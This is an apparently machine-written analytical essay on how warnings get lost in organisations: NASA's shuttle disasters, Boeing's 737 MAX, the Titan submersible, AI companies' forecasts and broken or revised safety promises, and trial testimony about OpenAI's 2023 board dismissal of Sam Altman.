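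The engineers were in a worse position than Thiokol's had been. They had to show that the wing was probably damaged before they could get the pictures they needed to show it. The request reached Ham without its reasons, so the warning lost most of its force between the third step and the fourth. Rocha's unsent email was a case of silence. Foam had fallen off during most launches for which NASA had clear pictures, and each safe landing had made the foam loss look more like a maintenance problem. Ham's belief that nothing could be done was also doubtful, because the board later judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but feasible if NASA had discovered the damage early enough.

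The board contrasted NASA with the US Navy's nuclear reactor programme, whose leaders ask for bad news and minority opinions. According to a passage quoted in *A Silent Safety Program*, if nobody disagrees, management itself has to examine the question critically. The board's interviews showed that it was hard to get dissenting opinions up through NASA's hierarchy.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's main organisational remedy was an independent technical authority, paid for by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would set technical requirements, approve every exception to them and decide what counted as an anomaly. This would make normalisation of deviance harder, because managers under pressure to launch could no longer declare damage from earlier flights normal. NASA created such an authority, and its 22 remaining shuttle flights all landed safely.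 But at the shuttle's overall rate of loss, NASA had about a 72 per cent chance of that result anyway, so the safe landings are only weak evidence that the remedy worked.

### Boeing's certifiers

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor caused a new flight-control program, MCAS, to push the nose down repeatedly. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the staff of the US House transportation committee, identified several missed chances to prevent the crashes. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing still designed the aircraft assuming that pilots would react within about four seconds, and the committee found no evidence that Boeing told the regulator, the Federal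 Aviation Administration (FAA), about the test. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether the failure of a single sensor could make MCAS malfunction, but Boeing kept the single-sensor design.

The 2015 question therefore failed at the fourth step, inside Boeing. The simulator result failed at the third, because it did not reach the regulator. The FAA relies on Boeing employees to do much of the certification work. They are supposed to act for the regulator, but Boeing pays them and manages their careers. In a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent of respondents said they had faced undue pressure, and 29 per cent feared consequences if they reported it. The survey doesn't show how many approved something they thought unsafe.

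The committee linked the pressure to competition with Airbus, which had launched a rival aircraft first. Boeing's managers hung a countdown clock in a conference room. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a manager at the factory that built the MAX, told the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers were making mistakes and that Boeing should halt production, but Boeing did not halt it. Investigators disagree about whether a factory fault contributed to the second crash. Ethiopia's final report (2022) attributed the sensor's failure to an electrical fault that probably arose when the aircraft was built, while the US National Transportation Safety Board thought a bird had probably struck the sensor.

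After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying because it believed new instructions to pilots would control the risk until Boeing changed the software. The second crash came about three months after the estimate. The committee's Democratic majority produced the report, and senior Republicans dismissed it as partisan, but the survey came from Boeing and the crash estimate from the FAA.

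### The Titan's chief executive

In June 2023 the submersible Titan imploded on its way to the wreck of the Titanic. Stockton Rush, the founder and chief executive of its operator, OceanGate, died with his four passengers. The US Coast Guard's 2025 report called the disaster preventable and said that Rush dismissed critics and that staff feared losing their jobs if they raised safety concerns.

David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, gave his superiors a written list of safety problems in January 2018. He particularly wanted better testing of the hull, which the company had made from carbon fibre, an unusual material for deep dives. The company dismissed him within days, a case of suppression that followed a warning made directly to the person with power to act. In March, outside specialists also warned Rush against skipping independent certification, but he thought such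 rules held back innovation and that sensors in the hull would warn him before it failed.

Lochridge complained to the federal agency that protects whistleblowers. OceanGate sued him, and he eventually settled and withdrew the complaint. The Coast Guard found that the agency had handled the case too slowly, and that the government had missed an early chance to intervene because the agency and the Coast Guard communicated poorly.

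His concerns about the hull soon proved reasonable. It cracked in 2019, and OceanGate replaced it with the one that later imploded. In July 2022 people aboard the Titan heard a loud bang near the end of a dive, and the sensors recorded a change in how the new hull responded to pressure. Rush had said he would rely on this kind of evidence, but the company kept the Titan in service the next year.

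### Warnings that came to nothing

On the morning of the launch, Challenger's managers heard another objection, about the ice covering much of the launch tower. Rockwell, which had built the orbiter, told NASA it could not assure that flying was safe. Its representatives never plainly said "don't launch", and Aldrich went ahead. The Rogers Commission criticised that decision but concluded that ice did not cause the accident. Few people would remember the warnings about the ice or the O-rings if the O-rings had held.

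Inquiries begin from disasters, so they leave out most of the warnings that weren't followed by one. Suppose that staff object before 100 of 1,000 launches, and that five of those 100 end in disaster, as does one of the other 900. Investigators will find an ignored warning behind five of the six disasters and may conclude that leaders should always listen. But a manager who receives a warning still has a 95 per cent chance of a safe launch. Launching may nevertheless be unwise, because the risk of disaster is 5 per cent rather than the roughly 0.1 per cent when nobody objects, and a week's delay may be a small loss by comparison.

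Knowing the outcome also changes how people read the evidence. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to estimate the probability of several possible endings to historical events. Those he had told that one ending had happened rated it more likely, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. At NASA, Vaughan found that signals that seemed unmistakable afterwards had looked weak, mixed or routine to the engineers at the time. A fair judgement of a leader therefore has to start from the information available when the leader made the decision, including the other warnings that needed attention.

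AI developers lack some of the evidence that made these inquiries possible. Feynman could compare NASA's claims with nearly 2,900 earlier solid-fuel rocket flights, of which 121 had failed. Without such a record, a chief executive who puts the risk of failure at 1 in 100,000 and a tester who puts it at 1 in 100 have no agreed way to settle their disagreement. American developers also don't need a regulator's certificate to release a model. Certification failed for the 737 MAX, but it left documents that investigators could later examine.

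NASA's engineers knew that O-rings were not supposed to burn, but an AI developer may not have decided in advance what its model should never do. Without such a standard, staff can explain away each strange result or miss it altogether, as OpenAI allegedly missed signs of trouble before the attack on Hugging Face. Before each training run, a company could write down which events would count as anomalies and give the power to reclassify them to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date.

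## AI leaders' forecasts and safety promises compared with results

AI companies lack a record of disasters, but their leaders have publicly made many predictions and promises with specific dates. Progress in the field largely determines whether a prediction that AI will write most of a company's code comes true. But a company controls whether it keeps a promise to give safety researchers a fifth of its computing power, so its leaders can't blame the technology for breaking it.

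### Six forecasts about capability

Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions* graded forecasts whose deadlines had passed and collected new ones. Five of the six forecasts below come from that collection, and the other is a goal OpenAI set for itself. Each has a deadline and comes from a frontier developer or its chief executive.

| Who and when | Forecast | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2024 | AI "smarter than any single human" | End of 2025 | Mostly false, in Taylor's judgement |
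| Amodei, March 2025 | AI "writing 90 percent of the code" | September 2025 | False, in Taylor's judgement |
| Zuckerberg, 2025 | AI writes most of the code for Meta's coding agents | 12 to 18 months later | Plausible, but unconfirmed for Meta |
| OpenAI, 2025 | AI capable of "very small discoveries" | End of 2026 | Apparently met |
| OpenAI, 2025 | An automated "research intern" | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
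| Altman, 2025 | AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term" | January 2029 | Not yet due |

(AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do almost any mental task a person can.)

Six hand-picked forecasts can't show how often leaders are wrong. Taylor graded 12 forecasts about 2025, of which nine overestimated progress and one, Taylor's own, underestimated it. That collection is also a convenience sample, and people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make memorable predictions about the year ahead.

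Amodei's forecast about code was too early but right about the direction. By June 2026, according to his *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI produced most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) put Claude's share of the code added to the company's own software at more than 80 per cent in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. A forecast in March 2025 that the share would stay below 10 per cent would have been much further off. These are Anthropic's own figures, though, and Taylor rejected line counts as a measure. An engineer may accept a thousand routine lines from a model and spend the rest of the day on ten difficult ones.

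Musk's forecast has moved back as time has passed, with little sign that he has learned from the earlier deadline. In 2024 he expected AI to overtake any single human in 2025. In 2025 he said superintelligence might arrive that year, and if not, "next year for sure".

In *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had met its goal of an AI research intern. It defined this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). This doesn't refute the claim, since interns also need help. But OpenAI chose the goal, defined success and measured the result, so the result is weaker evidence than an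 outside test would be.

The discovery forecast was easier to meet because almost any new result could count as a very small discovery. In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI models were beginning to make progress on unsolved mathematical problems.

Other forecasts are too vague to test. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman could easily imagine AI doing 30 to 40 per cent of the economy's tasks "in the not very distant future", but he gave no date. Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected "powerful AI", with abilities matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields, in late 2026 or early 2027. Amodei wrote in his January essay that it could be as little as one or two years away, or possibly much further. His wider range may be better calibrated, but it is also harder to prove wrong.

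Leaders have several reasons to make such predictions. Fast progress attracts investors, but Amodei also presents his forecasts as warnings. In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*, he said he had wanted to speak more forcefully as powerful systems came closer. An exaggerated warning would be a forecasting error, but not evidence that he was complacent about safety.

### Outsiders who expected too little

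Bold forecasts about AI have often proved reasonable. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared the predictions of 421 people with the results a year later. Most had some professional or academic experience of AI, and half expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

Their median forecasts were almost exactly right on two of five tests, one in mathematics and one in machine-learning research. They expected a top score of 62 per cent on a test of hacking skills, and the best model reached 82. On a test of simple computer tasks they expected 60 per cent, and the result was 72.6. Their forecast was too high only in software engineering, where they expected 88 per cent and the result was 80.9.

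Even that miss may be due more to flaws in the test than to the forecasters' judgment. OpenAI later audited 138 of the test's 500 problems and found that at least 59 per cent of those 138 could reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. If those roughly 82 problems rejected every correct answer, the highest legitimate score would be about 84 per cent.

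The forecasters underestimated revenue even more. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The starting figure in the survey, $4.7 billion, was outdated. But even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion would have given a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

Forecasters also gave a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI suggests that some forecasters overestimated how reluctant the company would be to report a higher risk. But the forecast was low mainly because they underestimated how much models could help people without specialist training.

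The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts, also concluded from benchmark results in 2026 that its typical expert was substantially underestimating progress. A chief executive who expected faster progress than most experts was therefore not necessarily overconfident. Test scores have been easier to predict than AI's effects on work, partly because tests have clear instructions and quick feedback. Several of the leaders' worst forecasts were about whole jobs or intelligence in general.

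### A fifth of the computing power

Reporters investigate broken promises more often than kept ones, so safety promises may be kept more often than the best-known cases suggest. Those cases can still show why a sincere promise might fail.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company aimed to solve the problem within four years and dedicated 20 per cent of the computing power it had already secured to the effort (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, and Jan Leike, a senior researcher, led the team.

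OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people familiar with the team's work, all of whom said it had never received anything close to 20 per cent. Senior managers also routinely refused its requests for extra chips. The sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or shares, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. When Leike resigned, he also complained publicly that the team had struggled for computing power.

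Kahn's sources disagreed about when the shortage began. Five said it grew worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, in which Sutskever took part. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the one member influential enough to argue for its share. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start.

The promise was also ambiguous. OpenAI had offered the computing power "over the next four years", and one source said nobody told the team whether this meant 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent a year, or very little until the fourth year. If the company's computing power grew from 100 units in July 2023 to 500 two years later, a team receiving 5 units a year would then have only 1 per cent of the total. OpenAI also expected other teams to contribute, so it might have counted their work towards the 20 per cent.

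On the loosest reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it closed the team, because the four years run until July 2027. But the promise was so vague that it was nearly useless to the people it was meant to help, since a team leader can't easily object to losing a share that nobody has defined.

OpenAI ended the four-year plan before anyone could find out whether it would work, so it would be unfair to count it as a failed technical forecast. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended a different approach, with more testing of the models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. This change of strategy may have been reasonable, but it does not explain why the team lacked chips while OpenAI still supported the original plan. The leaders may have been too optimistic about their own future priorities, since it is easy to promise chips before another team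 needs the same ones for a product.

### A promise to pause

Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, published in September 2023, set safeguard levels that became stricter as models became more capable. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The policy's original wording was less direct. In a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, Anthropic wrote that its system "implicitly requires" a temporary pause in training.

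The company removed this commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons, the first being that it was hard to tell when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finish, a more powerful model is available.

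Anthropic had also expected governments to help once the danger was clearer, but American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Finally, a company acting alone might be unable to meet the requirements for the most capable models. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, judged that protection against the most skilled state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

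In giving these reasons, Anthropic effectively admitted that it had been too optimistic about safety. It had expected clearer tests and more help from governments than it got. It did keep part of its original commitment by activating its third level of safeguards in May 2025, at what it considered a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy.

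Critics can fairly object that a promise to pause matters most when a company has a lot to lose by pausing. If the company can withdraw the promise just before that point, rivals and employees have little reason to rely on it. Anthropic answers that it could have technically kept the promise by writing easy requirements for the next levels, but that this would have defeated the promise's purpose.

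Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) keeps two conditional commitments to delay highly capable models. If the company has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, though it may resume if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have good safeguards and its own are worse.

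Neither commitment applies when the race is close and even one rival is careless, which is when commercial pressure is likely to be strongest. If every developer adopted the same rules, they could all continue with weak safeguards as long as they were level with one another. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei has said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a lead large enough to trigger the commitment may be unusual. Anthropic can still choose to wait, as it did in November 2026, but its safety team has weaker grounds to insist on a voluntary delay than on a binding one.

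### Frameworks promised in Seoul

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company had to state the level at which it would consider risks intolerable, and agreed not to develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risks below that level.

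xAI had published only a draft by the deadline and completed its framework about six months later. In December 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, listed about a dozen companies with published frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. More companies had joined the original 16 signatories by February 2025, so several signatories were still missing from the list ten months after the deadline.

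At the Bletchley summit, four major developers agreed to let the British government test their models before release. By late April 2024, three had not yet provided this access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

The easiest part of the Seoul agreement to check is whether each company published a document on time. The promise not to build an intolerably dangerous model matters more, but it is harder to check because each company largely judges for itself whether it has crossed its own thresholds. Anthropic signed the agreement, but its 2026 policy is hard to reconcile with this promise, because the company now says it cannot commit to following its own recommendations for the industry if others ignore them.

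### "Better us than a rival"

Some leaders who expect AI to be extremely dangerous continue to build it. When OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, it wrote that superintelligence could lead to "human extinction". Amodei argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI models are unpredictable and hard to control, and that a sufficiently capable one could threaten humanity. He also thinks the odds of overcoming the risks are good if people act carefully.

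David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of spreading fear to win favourable regulation. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thought Clark and Amodei were sincere. If they do believe AI is dangerous, they need a reason to keep developing it.

Amodei defends building powerful AI by arguing that somebody will build it anyway. He says the basic method is simple, so if one company declines, others will succeed nearly as fast, and if all companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian states would continue. In his view, a careful company at the frontier can at least study the most capable models, show rivals that safeguards are affordable, and influence the law.

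Whether this argument works depends partly on how much an extra competitor speeds up the race. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent if careless companies lead and 10 per cent if a careful one does. By competing, the careful company gains a 40 per cent chance of leading, which would cut the overall risk to 16 per cent if nothing else changed. But competing also makes everyone hurry, as extra teams can in the race model. If the extra haste adds three percentage points, the risk is 19 per cent and competing still helps slightly, but if it adds five, the risk rises to 21 per cent and competing has made matters worse.

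The exact figures are unknown, but Anthropic has plainly not been a slow competitor. WPXI reported that METR, after examining the company's internal data, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Amodei's claim that rivals would follow nearly as fast also weakens part of his case. If they are only months behind, a careful company has little time for extra safety work before they catch up, and it must do most of its good by setting an example and influencing regulation. The spread of safety frameworks after 2023 is evidence that a company can influence others in this way. Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment may also influence rivals.

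Every competitor can make the same argument. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, said in a debate quoted by Albergotti that if Anthropic builds AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Five developers may each sincerely believe they are the most careful, but at least four must be wrong, like the business partners who overrate their own contributions.

One of the five could still be right, so the argument should rest on evidence that outsiders can check. Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series* that Anthropic held back its first Claude model for roughly six months because it was unsure the model was safe. An outsider would have to weigh that delay against the company's later decisions and compare both with what its rivals did.

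The argument also concerns what one company should do if the others continue, and doesn't show that it is good for all of them to continue. Five developers could each prefer that all five stop, but carry on because none trusts the other four to stop. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and was debating Shapira, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on safety but that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

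Amodei rejects a general halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he sees no way to enforce one on authoritarian states. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He has, however, proposed restricting China's access to advanced chips so that democracies can build more slowly, and in November 2026 he called for blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Leaders who say they continue only because their rivals would continue anyway have good reason to support a rule that binds everyone. If they lobby against every such rule, that claim becomes harder to believe.

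## Sworn testimony about OpenAI's leadership

Executives have more reason to tell the truth about their companies under oath than in essays or interviews, because a witness who lies can be prosecuted and an opposing lawyer can confront him with his own messages. Many of the people who led OpenAI in 2023 testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, accused Altman and Brockman of betraying its charitable purpose to enrich themselves. The trial ran for three weeks in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Much of the questioning concerned the days in November 2023 when the board dismissed Altman and then took him back.

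### The case the board heard

In the autumn of 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board had six members. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, then the chief scientist, worked at the company. Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were independent directors.

In a pretrial deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever testified that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. He said it had not seemed feasible while most directors were obviously friendly with Altman, but then several directors left in quick succession for various reasons. He had talked about removing Altman with Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). Sutskever was a co-founder and sat on the board, but he had apparently held back a serious concern because raising it there seemed useless.

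Toner testified that the decision to dismiss Altman began when Sutskever confided in her. The three independent directors asked him for evidence, and he compiled a 52-page document, mostly from screenshots that Murati had given him. In it, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever sent the document to the directors in a disappearing email. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

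In *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) reported that Toner, one of the directors, said no single event had caused Altman's dismissal. She described a pattern involving his "honesty and candor" and his resistance to the board's oversight. McCauley, another director, said the board had real doubts about whether it could trust what Altman told it, according to the local news site Piedmont Exedra. She had joined in 2018 believing that OpenAI's structure could resist pressure from investors, but that structure worked only if the chief executive kept the directors informed.

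The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was one occasion when he apparently did not. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that the release had happened without any communication with it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Zilis works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, so a sceptic could discount her evidence. But Toner, who has no such tie, said in a 2024 podcast, though not under oath, that the directors learned of the launch from Twitter.

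OpenAI's lawyer exposed a serious weakness in Sutskever's document during the deposition. Sutskever had relied heavily on Murati and had not spoken to several other people whose experiences he described. Murati had passed on a claim from Brad Lightcap, an OpenAI executive, about Altman's departure from the start-up investor Y Combinator, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He suggested in the document that the directors speak to two senior researchers, but did not know whether anyone had. Asked why he had not approached the people he named, he said that it had not occurred to him and that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

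Some of what he called lying could also have been a reluctance to disappoint people. In one example, he said Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, then another senior researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. Murati, too, said her concern was that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite. A manager who hates conflict may do this without planning to deceive anyone. Whatever his motive, the directors would have had trouble overseeing him because they could not rely on what he told them.

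### Two models and the Deployment Safety Board

Two of the complaints concerned the Deployment Safety Board, a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that was meant to review certain models before release.

In 2022 Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the Deployment Safety Board had approved it. Two members of the US Congress raised the episode in a letter to Altman (The Verge, 2024), and Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee who had worked on preparing for AGI, described it at the trial. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she did not think the model itself posed a huge risk, but she worried about the precedent because the company would need reliable safety procedures when its models became more powerful.

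A company that skips a review for a harmless model may come to believe that skipping reviews is safe, much as NASA came to accept damaged O-rings. Campbell's testimony is weaker evidence about Altman personally, since Microsoft ran the test, but it suggests that the joint body could not reliably restrain one of the two companies that set it up.

Murati testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department thought GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, did not need review by the Deployment Safety Board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who led the legal department, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing", according to *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*. She called this a "misalignment".

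If Altman knew the statement was false, he was trying to bypass cautious advice, which would count as suppression even though nobody was threatened or punished. But he could have made an honest mistake. If a lawyer says a model needs no review as long as it has no important new abilities, a busy executive may remember only that it needs no review. Murati's testimony is stronger evidence that Altman misreported the legal advice than that he did so deliberately.

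Several witnesses brought up the episode, but not all of them had independent knowledge of it. Murati supplied every screenshot in the section of Sutskever's document about it, and Sutskever never asked Kwon what had happened. McCauley also told the court that Altman had misrepresented the legal advice, but she was an outside director and had probably learned of it from Murati or Sutskever. All three accusations may therefore come from Murati. Some press accounts of the trial also confuse GPT-4 Turbo with the model that Microsoft tested in India.

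Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further than Murati and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. He asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, to assume that this was true. Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that the review was skipped. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether the model had gone through the Deployment Safety Board, Sutskever said he didn't know. He also admitted that he had never known firsthand whether Altman supported or opposed a review.

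### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three independent directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They made Murati interim chief executive and replaced her within days with Emmett Shear, who came from outside the company. Sutskever had expected employees not to feel strongly either way.

McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI, offered to hire Altman, Brockman and other staff through a new subsidiary. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* noted that more than 750 employees, nearly the whole company, signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Sutskever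 recalled Toner replying that the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission.

That weekend the directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was very unhappy about the idea and said none of the other directors opposed it. The talks soon ended because Anthropic raised practical obstacles. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and Toner and McCauley left the board.

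The directors undoubtedly had the legal right to dismiss Altman, and they controlled the company's legal structure, but most of the company's value lay in the knowledge of people who could leave. Microsoft's offer made leaving much easier. Musk's lawyers noted that Microsoft already had access to OpenAI's intellectual property under its 2023 investment, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026). A departing engineer could therefore expect to keep working with the same colleagues on similar technology.

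Employees also had shares to protect. Press reports at the time described a planned sale in which staff could sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Suppose an engineer's stake is worth $1 million if most of her colleagues stay and almost nothing if they leave. Once she expects them to follow Altman, staying loyal to the board will not protect that money, but signing the letter might, because she keeps her job and her stake if the threat works. This reasoning would lead her to sign whether or not she thought Altman was honest.

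The number of signatures is therefore poor evidence of whether the directors were right. Many employees may have admired Altman or thought the board had behaved recklessly, and others may have signed because everyone around them had. The testimony does not show how much each motive mattered. Sutskever said he was not worried that weekend about losing his equity.

The board had also given employees little information to judge its decision by. Even Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, pressed the directors for a fuller justification. She testified that she wanted him to remain chief executive and that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Her position was not necessarily contradictory, since an executive can want the board to restrain her boss without dismissing him, and may be alarmed by what it does with her complaints.

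Sutskever later blamed the rushed process on the directors' inexperience in board matters. With more time, they could have corrected some of his errors by asking Kwon about the legal advice and Lightcap about Y Combinator. They might also have prepared Microsoft and found a successor the staff would accept. But every conversation would have increased the chance that Altman found out before they finished. Keeping the complaint secret from him left its mistakes uncorrected and the staff unprepared for the result.

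Sutskever changed his mind more about the consequences of the dismissal than about the accusations. He publicly regretted his part in it, signed the letter and voted for Altman's return. At the trial he said he had been trying to save the company from destruction. But under oath in 2026 he confirmed his written criticism and said that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI.

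His reversal shows the risk of relying on a board's power to dismiss a chief executive. A board may conclude that a chief executive is untrustworthy and still keep him because removing him would do more damage. Directors in that position need milder measures that they can actually use, such as delaying one release or hearing directly from the legal department. OpenAI's directors could have asked for such measures in 2023, but they lacked information and doubted that Altman would provide it.

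### Altman's answer and the WilmerHale review

Altman testified that he "was not trying to deceive the Board" and felt bad about the misunderstandings, according to KTVU's *Live updates* from the courtroom. He acknowledged a breakdown of trust and "a big difference of opinion". When Molo asked whether he was completely trustworthy, he replied "I believe so", according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). He accepted that people had called him deceptive but did not agree that they were right. These answers were general, and KTVU's log contains no reply from him to Murati's specific claim about the Deployment Safety Board.

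Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who sits on OpenAI's board, testified for the company in response to the wider charge that it had put profit before safety. He said that this had not been his experience and that about 200 people at the company worked on safety. Kolter joined the board in August 2024, so his testimony is relevant to how OpenAI has behaved since then, but he could not have witnessed what Altman told the directors in 2022 and 2023.

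After Altman's return, a special committee of two new OpenAI directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal. OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that trust between Altman and the earlier board had broken down, and that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that they had moved quickly, without warning important partners, making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

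According to the summary, the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, or OpenAI's finances. The Deployment Safety Board episodes are still relevant, because a director could believe that GPT-4 Turbo was harmless and still distrust a chief executive who misreported legal advice about it. But the finding contradicts a popular account that cautious directors dismissed Altman to stop a dangerous technology. Toner's testimony about honesty and oversight is closer to the summary than to that account.

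The review has the usual limits of an inquiry that a company commissions into itself. OpenAI chose what to publish, and outsiders cannot compare the summary with the interviews behind it. The investigators interviewed Sutskever, who said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but he had been too far removed from the process to judge the investigation. The findings were partly inconvenient for OpenAI because they confirmed that the earlier board had the right to do what it did.

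### Witnesses with something at stake

Nearly everyone who testified had a reason to prefer one version of events. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever were defending a decision that had failed in public. Murati and Sutskever have each founded an AI company that could benefit from OpenAI's troubles. On the other side, Brockman had a stake in OpenAI worth about $30 billion.

Sutskever had conflicting interests. He valued his stake in OpenAI at about $7 billion, and had said in his deposition that the company was probably paying his legal fees. A stake that large gave him reason to protect Altman, the company's chief executive. This makes his criticism of Altman more believable, along with his admission that he had failed to check parts of his own document.

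Musk had the most obvious commercial motive of any witness. He had founded the rival company xAI before he sued, and he was asking the court to remove Altman and Brockman and to undo OpenAI's conversion into a more conventional business. Under cross-examination, he agreed that for-profit AI companies, including xAI, create a safety risk. Campbell, whom Musk's lawyers had called, conceded that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than xAI's, though she described this opinion as speculative.

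Josh Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, testified about how Musk had treated dissent as one of its leaders. At a staff meeting in February 2018, Musk explained that he was leaving to pursue AGI elsewhere. Achiam objected that racing to build it would be reckless, and Musk called him a "jackass". Colleagues later rewarded Achiam with a donkey-shaped trophy, inscribed with a message telling him never to stop being a jackass for safety. Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, presented it. Musk's lawyer pointed out that Achiam has a stake in OpenAI worth more than $50 million, but an insult in front of the whole staff is hard to invent.

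Sutskever's memory was a further problem. He gave his deposition almost two years after the dismissal, and could not remember when D'Angelo had asked for evidence or say with confidence when he himself had left OpenAI. Documents from the time are more reliable on such points. During his absence, for example, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were going well or badly, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." The message shows that the two stayed in contact while she was running the company in his place, but not which side she was on.

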